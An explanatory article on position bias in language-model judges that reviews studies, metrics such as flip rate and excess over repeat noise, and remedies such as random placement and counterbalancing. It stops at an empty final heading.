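# Position bias in language-model judges and the random placement of candidate responses

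## What does it mean for a judging model to favour a position?

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by other models or by people. It has position bias if an answer's place in the prompt systematically affects its verdict, regardless of the answer's quality. For example, a judge with this bias might compare two answers to the same question and choose the first more often than its quality warrants. Saying that a judge "favours" a position describes this pattern in its verdicts and does not imply that the model has a wish or motive.

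Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could use to check responses. The most visible use is ranking models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a benchmark of office work in which a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and returns the preferred one or a tie. The firm converts many of these results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. This method can work well, and *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy where correct answers exist.

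Judges also help train models. They label preference data, which are pairs of answers marked better and worse that a model learns from, or their verdicts serve directly as the reward. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and training reinforces the winners. When judges are used in training, skewed verdicts change the model itself rather than its place on a leaderboard.

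All of these examples use pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to one question and names the better one or declares a tie. The judge can instead score one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Comparing every model with every other requires many more comparisons as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to change more than comparison results do when the evaluator switches judges. Scoring answers separately also means the judge sees no order of answers, but the order of other parts of the prompt can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that rearranging the criteria in a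 scoring prompt can shift the scores enough to alter a ranking.

### One pair in both orders

Zheng and colleagues printed a pair of answers, written by the chat models GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, for which the order decided the winner. Shortened and reworded, the judging prompt comes to this:

> Decide which of the two answers below is better. Do not let their order influence you. Explain your reasoning briefly, then finish with "A", "B" or "tie".
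>
> Question: What etiquette should a business visitor to Japan know?
>
> Answer A: Bow in greeting. Give and take business cards with both hands. Arrive early. Dress conservatively. Learn a few Japanese phrases. Bring a small gift. Let the host start eating first.
>
> Answer B: Greet people with a handshake and a bow. Read a business card before you put it down. Use titles and avoid direct eye contact in meetings. Be punctual. Choose gifts with care. Mind your table manners. Speak indirectly.

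GPT-4, the judge, picked the answer with the dress code when that answer came first. Its stated reason was that this answer was more detailed and covered dress and language, which the other left out. When the researchers swapped the two, GPT-4 picked the answer with the advice on eye contact, again for being more detailed, and its explanation listed titles, eye contact and styles of communication.

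Both explanations sound reasonable, but they cannot both be right. The original answers make seven points each and share five topics (greetings, cards, punctuality, gifts and dining). Each time, GPT-4 credited whichever answer came first for its two extra topics. It reversed its judgement even though the full prompt included instructions to disregard the order and to explain before deciding.

With three possible verdicts in each order, a judge can return nine combinations, which fall into four outcomes:

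| Outcome | Order 1: X, then Y | Order 2: Y, then X |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner twice | X wins (or Y wins) | X wins (or Y wins) |
| First place twice | X wins | Y wins |
| Second place twice | Y wins | X wins |
| A tie in at least one order | tie, or any verdict | any verdict, or tie |

The etiquette pair belongs in the second row. This is easy to get backwards when reading raw output, because the usual prompt labels whichever response comes first "A". A judge that replies "A" in both orders looks consistent but has picked two different winners. The last row includes pairs with a tie in both orders, which are consistent, and pairs with a tie in one order and a win in the other, which are a partial change. A study's figures depend on whether it counts these partial changes as changed.

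### Tendency, chance and labels

One reversed verdict is weak evidence of position bias, because a language model's output is often partly random and its verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent judges the same prompts twice, and on one set of questions Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts the second time. A judge has a position bias if, over a large set of pairs, its verdicts depend on the order of the responses by more than this randomness would explain.

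A judge with a weak overall lean can still give unstable verdicts. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, and chooses the first answer both times on 20 pairs and the second both times on another 20. It has no overall lean, yet the order decides the winner of 40 pairs. Real judges mix the two patterns. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that they chose the first answer in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second on 4.2%, a clear lean towards the first position. They kept their verdict on only 64.8%. The remaining 16% or so are presumably pairs with a tie in one order only, which a count of first-place and second-place choices would miss.

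A judge can also favour the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its response when the order changed. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in one.

A judge that appears to favour the first answer may instead favour the name attached to it, a preference called label bias. If the first answer is always named "Assistant A", a judge that favours the letter A gives the same verdicts as one that favours the first position. Swapping the answers doesn't distinguish the two biases, because the names stay in place. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and then ran the comparison with the usual names and again with the assistants renamed.

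Under the usual names, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs and the second on none. After the renaming, the figures were 11.2% and 28.7%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for a name. GPT-4 favoured the first answer on 30.0% of pairs before the change and 28.7% after, so its preference did depend on position. The pairs were designed to be hard to tell apart, some nearly impossible even for people, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. They do show that swapping the answers is not enough to tell whether a judge favours a position or a name. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested long lists of options instead of pairs. It reversed the candidates' index numbers and concluded that the models preferred early candidates mainly because of their order.

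### Random placement and counterbalancing

Evaluators have two standard remedies for position bias. With random placement, they choose at random which answer the judge sees first in each pair. This requires no extra calls to the judge, and over many pairs neither side gains from the order on average. With counterbalancing, they have the judge compare every pair in both orders and combine the two verdicts. Each answer then appears once in each position, but this takes twice as many calls.

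For the etiquette pair, random placement would have chosen the winner by chance, and nobody looking at the result would have known. Judging the pair in both orders exposes the disagreement, but the evaluator then needs a rule for handling it. Zheng and colleagues called random placement the more "aggressive" option, effective at a large scale. For their own experiments they chose the "conservative" one, in which an answer won only if it won in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

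Both remedies are used in evaluation and training in 2026. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) evaluates models with nearly the same prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 and shuffles the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order while collecting rewards, whereas *Pairwise Preference Reward* sends each pair to its judge twice. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that developers who generate preference labels by machine commonly judge pairs in both orders.

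### How a swap changed the winner

The finding that made these precautions standard dates from the spring of 2023. The makers of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, had popularised a cheap way to compare chatbots, in which GPT-4 scores two answers placed in the same prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used that prompt on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges, and ran every comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders. The prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each answer and then an explanation, and the answer with the higher score won. This is a pairwise comparison even though it produces scores, because the judge receives both answers in the same prompt.

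The table compares Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. The last column gives the share of questions on which the result changed with the order of the responses, including changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Opponent of Vicuna-13B | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
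| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

The result in the third row is well known. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 66 when they came second. Anyone could have made either model win just by choosing the order of the answers. ChatGPT was judging its own answers, but a preference for them would have pushed the same way in both orders, so it cannot explain the difference.

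The order mattered much less to GPT-4 when one answer was clearly better. Its verdicts on comparisons with Alpaca hardly changed when the order was swapped. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the gap between the two scores and found that GPT-4's verdicts were unstable mostly when the gap was a point or less, and fairly steady when it was three points or more. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) later confirmed with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations that the quality gap strongly affects position bias.

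It is harder to say which position a model will favour. In these tests GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Yet GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, strongly favoured the first in the tests of Zheng and colleagues, which used a different prompt and different answers. The wording of the prompt seems a likely reason. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare its own answers with Vicuna's and name the better one directly, without scores, the share of results that changed when the answers were swapped fell from 82.5% to 50.0%. A preference measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

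To test whether removing the bias made the judges more accurate, three of the researchers labelled the 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers and used the majority label as the reference. With the original prompt and a random order, GPT-4 agreed with the reference on 52.7% of questions and ChatGPT on 44.4%. The researchers then asked for the explanation before the scores, sampled three judgments in each order and averaged all the scores. This raised agreement to 62.5% for GPT-4 and 58.7% for ChatGPT.

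Most of that gain came from the explanations and the repeated sampling. With the same number of calls, six judgments in one randomly drawn order reached 60.9% for GPT-4 and 55.6% for ChatGPT. Counterbalancing added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or between one and three questions out of 80. These differences are too small to show how much a balanced order improves accuracy. The reference labels were also uncertain, since each of the three labellers matched the majority on only 71.7% of questions on average.

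The experiment is much better evidence that order can decide a contest than of how often it does, because it covered only 80 questions and two match-ups, and its judges have long been superseded. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when the answers were swapped than when the same prompt was resent. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for the 2026 language-model judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

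## How is position bias measured and told apart from chance?

When a verdict changes after two answers are swapped, the cause can be their order or chance. No single measure separates the two, and researchers often use "position bias" to mean different quantities. The invented table below is small enough that the common measures can be computed by hand. A judge compares ten pairs of answers, X and Y, and must name a winner each time. It judges each pair twice with X first, using the identical prompt, and then once with Y first.

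| Pairs | Winner, X first | Winner, same prompt again | Winner, Y first | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | X | X | X | same winner |
| 4, 5, 6 | Y | Y | Y | same winner |
| 7, 8 | X | X | Y | first place twice |
| 9 | X | Y | Y | first place twice |
| 10 | Y | Y | X | second place twice |

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes after the swap. Pairs 7 to 10 flip, so the rate is 4/10, or 40%. Shi and colleagues report the share of pairs whose winner stays the same, which they call position consistency. Here it is 60%.

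The share of first-place choices counts how often the judge names the answer shown first, over both orders. Leaving out the repeated prompts, that happens in 12 of 20 verdicts, or 60%. A pair with a stable winner always adds one first-place verdict and one second-place verdict, so only flipped pairs can move the share away from 50%. If the judge chooses first place twice on f of n pairs and second place twice on s of them, then

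first-place share = 1/2 + (f − s) / 2n

which gives 1/2 + (3 − 1)/20, again 60%.

Preference fairness, another measure from Shi and colleagues, also shows the direction of the flips. It multiplies each of the two counts by its own share of the flipped pairs and subtracts: 1 × 1/4 − 3 × 3/4 = −2. It then rescales the result to run from −1 (every pair flips towards first place) to +1 (every pair flips towards second place), which gives −0.2. The raw score always simplifies to s − f, so preference fairness is (s − f)/n. When the judge has to pick a winner, preference fairness gives the same information as the first-place share.

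Repetition stability uses the repeated prompts instead of the swapped ones. It is the share of times the judge gave its most common verdict on a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Pair 9 scores 1/2 and the other nine pairs score 1, so the judge's stability is 0.95.

Here is how the invented judge compares with three simpler ones:

| Judge | Flip rate | First-place share | Preference fairness | Repetition stability |
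|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the table | 40% | 60% | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Always takes first place on two pairs, second place on two others, and follows quality on six | 40% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin (averages) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always takes first place | 100% | 100% | −1 | 1 |

The second judge, which is unstable but favors neither position, would pass any test based on the first-place share. The last judge is perfectly stable but useless, and something close to this occurs in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias as the distance of the first-place share from 50%. For Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, the distance was 19 percentage points, although the model's repeatability was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An evaluator who only repeated the same prompts would have rated it among the most dependable judges.

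### Why a flip may be chance

Randomness in a judge's output decides the winner more often when the two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) describes this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, in which the probability that one answer wins depends only on the difference in strength between the two. When the answers are equally strong, that probability is 50%, and a second verdict is as likely to contradict the first as to repeat it.

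Brocai and Becker asked judges which of two school texts was easier to understand and compared the verdicts with teachers' ratings. GPT-5.4 mini flipped on 34% of pairs in the quarter that the teachers had rated closest together, and on 4% in the quarter rated farthest apart. Chance could explain this pattern, but so could position bias, which Shi and colleagues found is also strongest on close pairs. Brocai and Becker did not send any prompt twice, so their flip rates mix the two effects. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that two other studies changed the design of a judge and counted the changed verdicts, also without a rerun for comparison.

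The direction of the flips helps distinguish position bias from chance. Suppose a judge picks X over Y with probability p, whatever the order. It chooses first place twice if it picks X when X is first and Y when Y is first, which has probability p(1 − p). It chooses second place twice with the same probability. Chance flips therefore split evenly between the two places, however hard the pairs are, and a lopsided split suggests that the order affects the judge's choices. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini had similar flip rates, 22% and 20%, but nano chose first place twice on 61% of its flipped pairs and mini on 97%. Chance can't explain mini's figure. An even split doesn't show that the flips are due to chance, though, because the second judge in the table of four also splits its flips evenly and has no randomness.

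Brocai and Becker also conclude that flip rates are a poor guide to choosing a judge. Across six judges and two collections of texts, a judge's consistency on the most distant pairs correlated strongly (0.90) with how well it reproduced the human ranking, but its consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). With only twelve data points, the weaker correlation is very uncertain. The argument also relies on the fact that they judged every pair in both orders. Chance flips on close pairs average out in any order, but flips that favor the first answer 97% of the time would not average out if one model's answers always came first.

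### Subtracting the changes that chance makes

A more direct approach is to measure chance and subtract it, as Lukassen and colleagues did with their resent prompts. They call the result the excess:

E = share of verdicts that change after the swap − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

For the invented judge this is 40% − 10% = 30%.

Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated can reverse a comparison between judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on a repeat, an excess of 6 points. Jev, a typed decision model (a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text), changed 10% after a swap and 2% on a repeat, an excess of 8 points. Jev therefore looks more biased after the subtraction, even though it changed fewer verdicts after a swap.

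The excess tends to understate the effect of the order, because two changes can cancel. Let r be the share of verdicts that chance changes and c the share that the order alone would change. With two possible verdicts, one that changes for both reasons ends up where it started. If the two act independently, the share that differs after a swap is

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r

and subtracting r leaves E = c(1 − 2r). Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the order 20. Chance turns 2 of those 20 back and changes 8 of the other 80, so an evaluator sees 26 changes. Subtracting 10 leaves 16 instead of 20. Independence is also a generous assumption, since chance and order both act mostly on close pairs. The more they coincide, the more changes cancel and the further E falls short.

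The excess could overstate the effect if a judge were noisier on swapped prompts than on repeated ones, or by chance in a small sample. Lukassen and colleagues used a permutation test to check for chance. If order has no effect, swapping the responses is equivalent to repeating the prompt, so the labels "repeated" and "swapped" on the two later verdicts are interchangeable. The test randomly exchanges these labels within each pair, thousands of times, and records how often the resulting excess is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

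In the invented table, the exchange matters only for pairs 7, 8 and 10, where one of the two later verdicts differs from the original and the other doesn't. All three differ in the same direction, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, under random labels. So an excess of 30 points on ten pairs is weak evidence. Lukassen and colleagues used 439 pairs and report a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 5 points. The 5-point minimum is a matter of judgement, but it is useful because a judge that almost never varies by chance can show a statistically significant excess from a handful of flips.

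Tev1, another typed decision model, gave both answers the same probability on 414 of 15,195 requests, and each time the interface returned "A", the option shown first. These ties had to be removed because counting them as verdicts would have recorded indecision as a preference for the first answer.

Repetition stability is harder to use for this purpose because it isn't on the same scale as a flip rate. Shi and colleagues sent each prompt in a sample three times, and took stability values generally above 0.85 as evidence that the position bias of capable judges was not random variation. With two options, three verdicts either all agree (score 1) or split two to one (score 2/3). An average of 0.85 therefore means that the verdicts split on 45% of prompts, and that two verdicts on the same prompt have a 30% chance of differing. Chance alone could then produce a flip rate of about 30%. At a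 stability of 0.95 that rate is 10%, which is still worth subtracting from the measured flip rate.

### The 50% bound

A very high flip rate can rule out chance as the only cause even if nobody sent the same prompt twice. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this argument in *Who Judges Matters*, a study of whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Four open models each compared 1,164 pairs in both orders.

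Suppose first that the order has no effect. The judge has a preferred answer in each pair and picks it with probability p each time. It flips if it picks the preferred answer and then the other, or the other way round, so the flip rate is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This rate is 18% at p = 0.9 and peaks at 50% at p = 1/2, where the judge has no real preference. The 50% limit holds even if p varies from pair to pair, because an average of rates that are all 50% or lower can't exceed 50%.

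Now suppose that the judge ignores the answers and chooses first place with probability q. Choosing the same place in both orders means naming different winners, so the flip rate is

q² + (1 − q)²

This is never below 50%, and it reaches 100% when the judge always chooses the same place. Solving each equation for the reported rates gives the following:

| Judge | Flip rate | p, if only chance acts | q, if only place matters |
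|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | impossible | 0.88 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | impossible | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | 0.62 | impossible |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | 0.70 | impossible |

Gemma's rate is too far above the limit for chance to explain. The evidence is weaker for Yi, whose 53.4% is a little over two standard errors above 50% if the 1,164 pairs are independent. They aren't quite independent, because they come from 194 prompts with four answers each. For Llama and Qwen, Awuni and colleagues conclude that the flip rate alone isn't enough to distinguish chance from a mild position bias.

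Over all four judges, the first-place share was 77.8%. By the formula for that share, pairs in which the judge chose the first-placed response both times outnumbered pairs in which it chose the second-placed response both times by about 56% of all pairs. The overall flip rate was 55.4%, so nearly every flip must have favored first place (a few ties make the arithmetic inexact). If Llama's and Qwen's flips had split evenly, as chance flips do, the overall share could not have exceeded about 67%, so the order evidently affected those two judges as well.

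Gemma's flip rate alone does not show how much its verdicts depend on content. Awuni and colleagues interpret its q of 0.88 as a sign that its single verdicts reflect little stable preference for content. But a judge that always picks the first response on 78.8% of pairs and follows quality on the rest would have the same flip rate, and about a fifth of its verdicts would still be informative. Resending the prompts in the same order would distinguish the two cases, because only a judge with little stable preference would change its verdicts.

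### Test sets that always show the better answer first

Accuracy alone can hide position bias, depending on the order of answers in the test set. For example, a judge might recognise the better answer on 60% of pairs and choose the first answer on the other 40%. The same judge would be 100% accurate if the better answer always came first, 60% accurate if it always came second, and 80% accurate on average if the order were random. In a test set where the better answer always comes first, a judge that leans towards second place would look worse than it is.

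Lukassen and colleagues took their prompts from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, and found that its data always showed the better answer first, so they shuffled the order before testing. RewardBench, a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers, had the same flaw, so Norman and colleagues randomized the order of each pair.

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, does not help when every correct label is the same. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement between judge and labels, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. If every correct label is "A", a judge that replies "A" on 80% of pairs is right on 80% of them, but its expected chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is zero. An excellent judge would also have a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues had predicted values near zero on RewardBench for this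 reason. With randomized positions, the values for their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### How much verdicts vary when nothing changes

Two studies repeated judgments many times to see how much they vary. In one, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The reported "flip rate", which averages 13.6%, is the share of trials that departed from the most common verdict on a question. It doesn't measure the effect of swapping the answers. It is also lower than the chance that two trials disagree, which is about 18% for GPT-4o mini when calculated from the published counts, assuming each question had only two outcomes. The flip rate varied widely between questions. For each judge, it was zero on more than a quarter of them and above 20% on about as many. Setting the temperature to zero,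 so that the model takes the most likely word instead of drawing one at random, lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Yagubyan also reports a first-place bias, because answer "A" won the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o mini as judge. The design doesn't support that conclusion. The paper describes "A" both as the answer shown first and as the answer written by GPT-4o mini, but also describes the order as random from trial to trial. These descriptions can't all be true. If the order was fixed, the judge may have preferred those answers regardless of position, possibly because it had written them, a confound that Yagubyan acknowledges. If the order was random, the trials were not identical, and the 13.6% includes any effect of position.

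*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures chance more cleanly. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero with an unchanged prompt. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed between 0.13% of the time, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, and 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate was about 5%, concentrated in the 12.5% of comparisons where the verdict changed at least once in ten runs. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that depend on how a provider groups requests, but did not test this. The true variation may be larger, since the provider may have returned some stored replies.

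The main experiment always put the reference answer first, which is the right way to isolate chance but means the results cannot show position bias. A pilot on 80 prompts swapped the order of answers from two Gemini models. Haiku's repeated verdicts disagreed 2.86% of the time in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair of models, but the evidence is weaker than that, because similar disagreement rates within each order do not show that the verdicts match between orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would never disagree with itself in either order. The stable overall winner rules out that extreme, but one model was clearly stronger, and a moderate bias would not have changed which model won. Ayyagari notes that bias remains possible on closely matched pairs.

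An evaluator can also remove the quality gap by showing the judge the same answer twice, so that any verdict other than a tie is an error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports that most judges passed this test easily. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. But when it compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, in both orders, it chose the same position both times for 58 of them. Recognising a duplicate is evidently easier than ignoring the order of two different answers that deserve a tie.

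A judge's flip rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. On the same 60 pairs, Qwen 2.5 32B picked the same position in both orders for 5 pairs, and declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other for another 21. Its flip rate is 8% if only a change of winner counts, and 43% if a change to or from a tie counts too.

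## How strong is position bias in the judges of 2026?

Swapping two answers hardly changes the verdicts of the newest text-generating judges, at least on ordinary chat answers. In five such models from 2026, swapping changed 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than chance alone would. Other judges that researchers used that year were far more sensitive to order, and one chose whichever summary came second in about 80% of pairs.

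### Fifteen judges on the same pairs

In the broadest comparison, Lukassen and colleagues gave identical material to seven text-writing judges and eight typed decision models in October 2026. Their position test used 439 questions from five public collections of preference data, on subjects from code to role play. Each question came with two answers, one labeled in the collection as preferred and the other as rejected. In one pair, a user asks an assistant how far it is from Paris. The assistant explains in the preferred answer that an AI has no physical location, and in the rejected one says that it isn't sure of the distance.

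The prompt told every judge to weigh six qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and not to let the order of the answers influence its decision. The text-writing judges had to give a short explanation and then name a winner, and they could not declare a tie. The typed models received the same instruction but did not have to explain their choice, and the researchers counted the answer with the higher probability as the winner.

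The last column of the table is the excess, the change beyond chance. Rounding puts a few rows off by a point.

| Judge | Kind | Changed on a repeat | Changed after the swap | Excess in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | text, older | 4% | 41% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | text, older | 5% | 26% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | text, 2026 | 9% | 15% | 6 (2 to 9) |
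| Qwen3.8-27B | text, 2026 | 9% | 15% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | text, 2026 | 4% | 7% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | text, 2026 | 2% | 5% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | text, 2026 | 3% | 4% | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Tev1 | typed | 0% | 24% | 24 (20 to 29) |
| Kev | typed | 0% | 19% | 19 (15 to 23) |
| Clef Flash | typed | 0% | 19% | 19 (16 to 23) |
| Solar Decide | typed | 10% | 24% | 15 (11 to 20) |
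| Clef | typed | 0% | 14% | 14 (11 to 17) |
| D1 | typed | 0% | 13% | 12 (9 to 16) |
| Jev | typed | 2% | 10% | 8 (6 to 11) |
| Perplexity Decider | typed | 0% | 8% | 8 (5 to 10) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o received the same instruction as the other judges to ignore the order of the responses, so the instruction alone doesn't prevent position bias. It may still help the newer judges, but the experiment had no runs without it for comparison.

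Order has only small effects on the text-writing judges of 2026, but for four of the five these effects are probably real. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has "almost disappeared" from these judges, and that none has a bias by their rule, which requires the whole interval to lie above 5 points. A judge can have a bias without meeting that rule. The intervals for Haiku and Qwen reach 9 and 10 points, and the permutation test found some effect of order in every 2026 text judge except Gemini. If chance and order act independently, allowing for changes that cancel raises the 6 points for Haiku and Qwen to about 7.

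All eight typed decision models have a position bias by the same rule, and even the two least affected, Jev and Perplexity Decider, are more biased than any text-writing judge of 2026. Most of the eight return the same verdict almost every time they receive the same prompt, so nearly all of their flips come from the order of the responses. Their bias matters because a typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as a typical 2026 text judge, which makes it tempting to use them on a large scale.

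Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers flips 10% of Jev's verdicts, and two other studies they cite found similar rates, between 3.7% and 11.1%. The layout of the request also affects some models' flip rates. When Lukassen and colleagues put the question and each answer into separate fields without changing the wording, Clef Flash's flip rate rose from 19% to 27%, while Jev's stayed at 10%.

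Counting flips can also miss part of the effect, because the swap can move a typed model's probability a long way without moving it past 50%. For the median typed model, the swap moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the winner on roughly a fifth of the pairs. These shifts matter to anyone who uses the probability itself as a score, though an evaluator who only counts winners can ignore them.

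The judges also disagree on which place is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured the first answer. Moving an answer to second place lowered its share of wins by about 40 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22 with GPT-4o. Among the text judges of 2026, only Qwen leans noticeably, by 6 to 8 points towards first place. Among the typed models, second place raised an answer's share of wins by 17 to 19 points with Tev1 and lowered it by 14 to 17 with Solar Decide. With Perplexity Decider the average change was zero, although 8% of its verdicts flipped, so the flips must have gone about equally in both directions.

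### A judge that nearly always chose the second summary

The results for summaries in *BayesJudge*, also from October 2026, look very different. The researchers took 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems, and drew 1,000 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair covering the same article. Three judges compared each pair in both orders at temperature zero. The table counts the pairs for which the judge's response changed with the order. The "other" column presumably holds pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

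| Judge | Second place twice | First place twice | Other | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 | 113 | 908 |
| GPT-4o mini | 273 | 27 | 29 | 329 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 38 | 36 | 142 |

When the two responses swapped places, Haiku 4.5 changed its winner on 79.5% of pairs, above the 50% maximum that chance alone could produce. GPT-4o mini changed its winner on 30% of pairs and favoured the second position by ten to one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its winner on about 11% and had a much weaker position preference.

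*BayesJudge* also estimates an order effect for each judge, b, which measures how much being shown first helps an answer. In its statistical model, the odds that the second of two equally good summaries beats the first are e^(−2b) to 1, leaving ties aside. The estimates of b are −2.35 for Haiku 4.5 (odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of the second summary), −0.57 for GPT-4o mini (about 3 to 1) and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (about 5 to 4). The uncertainty range for DeepSeek's estimate includes zero.

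How can one Claude Haiku change the winner on 80% of pairs and its successor on 15%? Almost everything differs between the two experiments. Haiku 4.5 is the older model. Its prompt demanded a single letter with no explanation, allowed a tie and said nothing about ignoring the order. The summaries were also hard to tell apart, at least for people. Eight human raters had scored each of them, and on an average pair their preferences were about as divided as if four had chosen one summary and four the other. (Five of the eight were crowdworkers, whose ratings may have been careless, so this could exaggerate how close the summaries were.)

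Something about Haiku 4.5 must contribute, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the same summaries with the same prompt and changed the winner on only 11% of them. But Haiku doesn't always favor the second answer so strongly. When it compared two Gemini models in Ayyagari's pilot, the same model won in both orders, which could not have happened if Haiku had picked the second answer four times in five. The strong preference seems to depend on both Haiku 4.5 and something in the task or prompt, and no experiment so far has separated their effects.

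### A panel that flips mostly on close calls

Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, had a larger sample and used their judges to compare the difficulty of questions rather than the quality of answers. *FrontierFinance* is a benchmark of questions for AI agents that do investment research. To rank the questions by difficulty, the researchers had three judges compare them in pairs and name the one that would take a financial analyst more effort.

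Each judge returned a winner, a brief rationale and a confidence from 1 (close) to 3 (very clear). Ties were allowed but discouraged. The panel's verdict averaged the three judgments, taking into account which response each judge chose and how confident it was. The judges then compared 20,000 of the pairs again with the responses in the opposite order. The table gives the share of these pairs for which the winner changed.

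| Judge | All pairs | Very clear | Clear | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of all three | 7% | 2% | 11% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 21% | 5% | 28% | 44% |

The panel flips less often than its best member, because averaging cancels flips that the judges don't share. Averaging would not remove a preference for the same position if all three judges had it.

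The flips hardly affected the ranking. Zhang and colleagues gave close calls less than a third of the weight of clear ones when they calculated the difficulty scores. The rank correlation between the original scores and those recalculated from the swapped verdicts was 0.996, and 95.4% of the questions kept their label of easy, medium or hard.

It's hard to say how much of the flipping is position bias. Zhang and colleagues didn't resend any prompt in the same order, so the flip rates include chance variation, and they don't report how often the judges favored the first response over the second. Ayyagari found that Sonnet 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 9.7% of identical comparisons, depending on the benchmark. If it was that noisy here, chance would account for most of its 11% flip rate. Sonnet 4.5 also declared the most ties of the three judges, which left fewer winners to flip.

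### Why the figures differ so much

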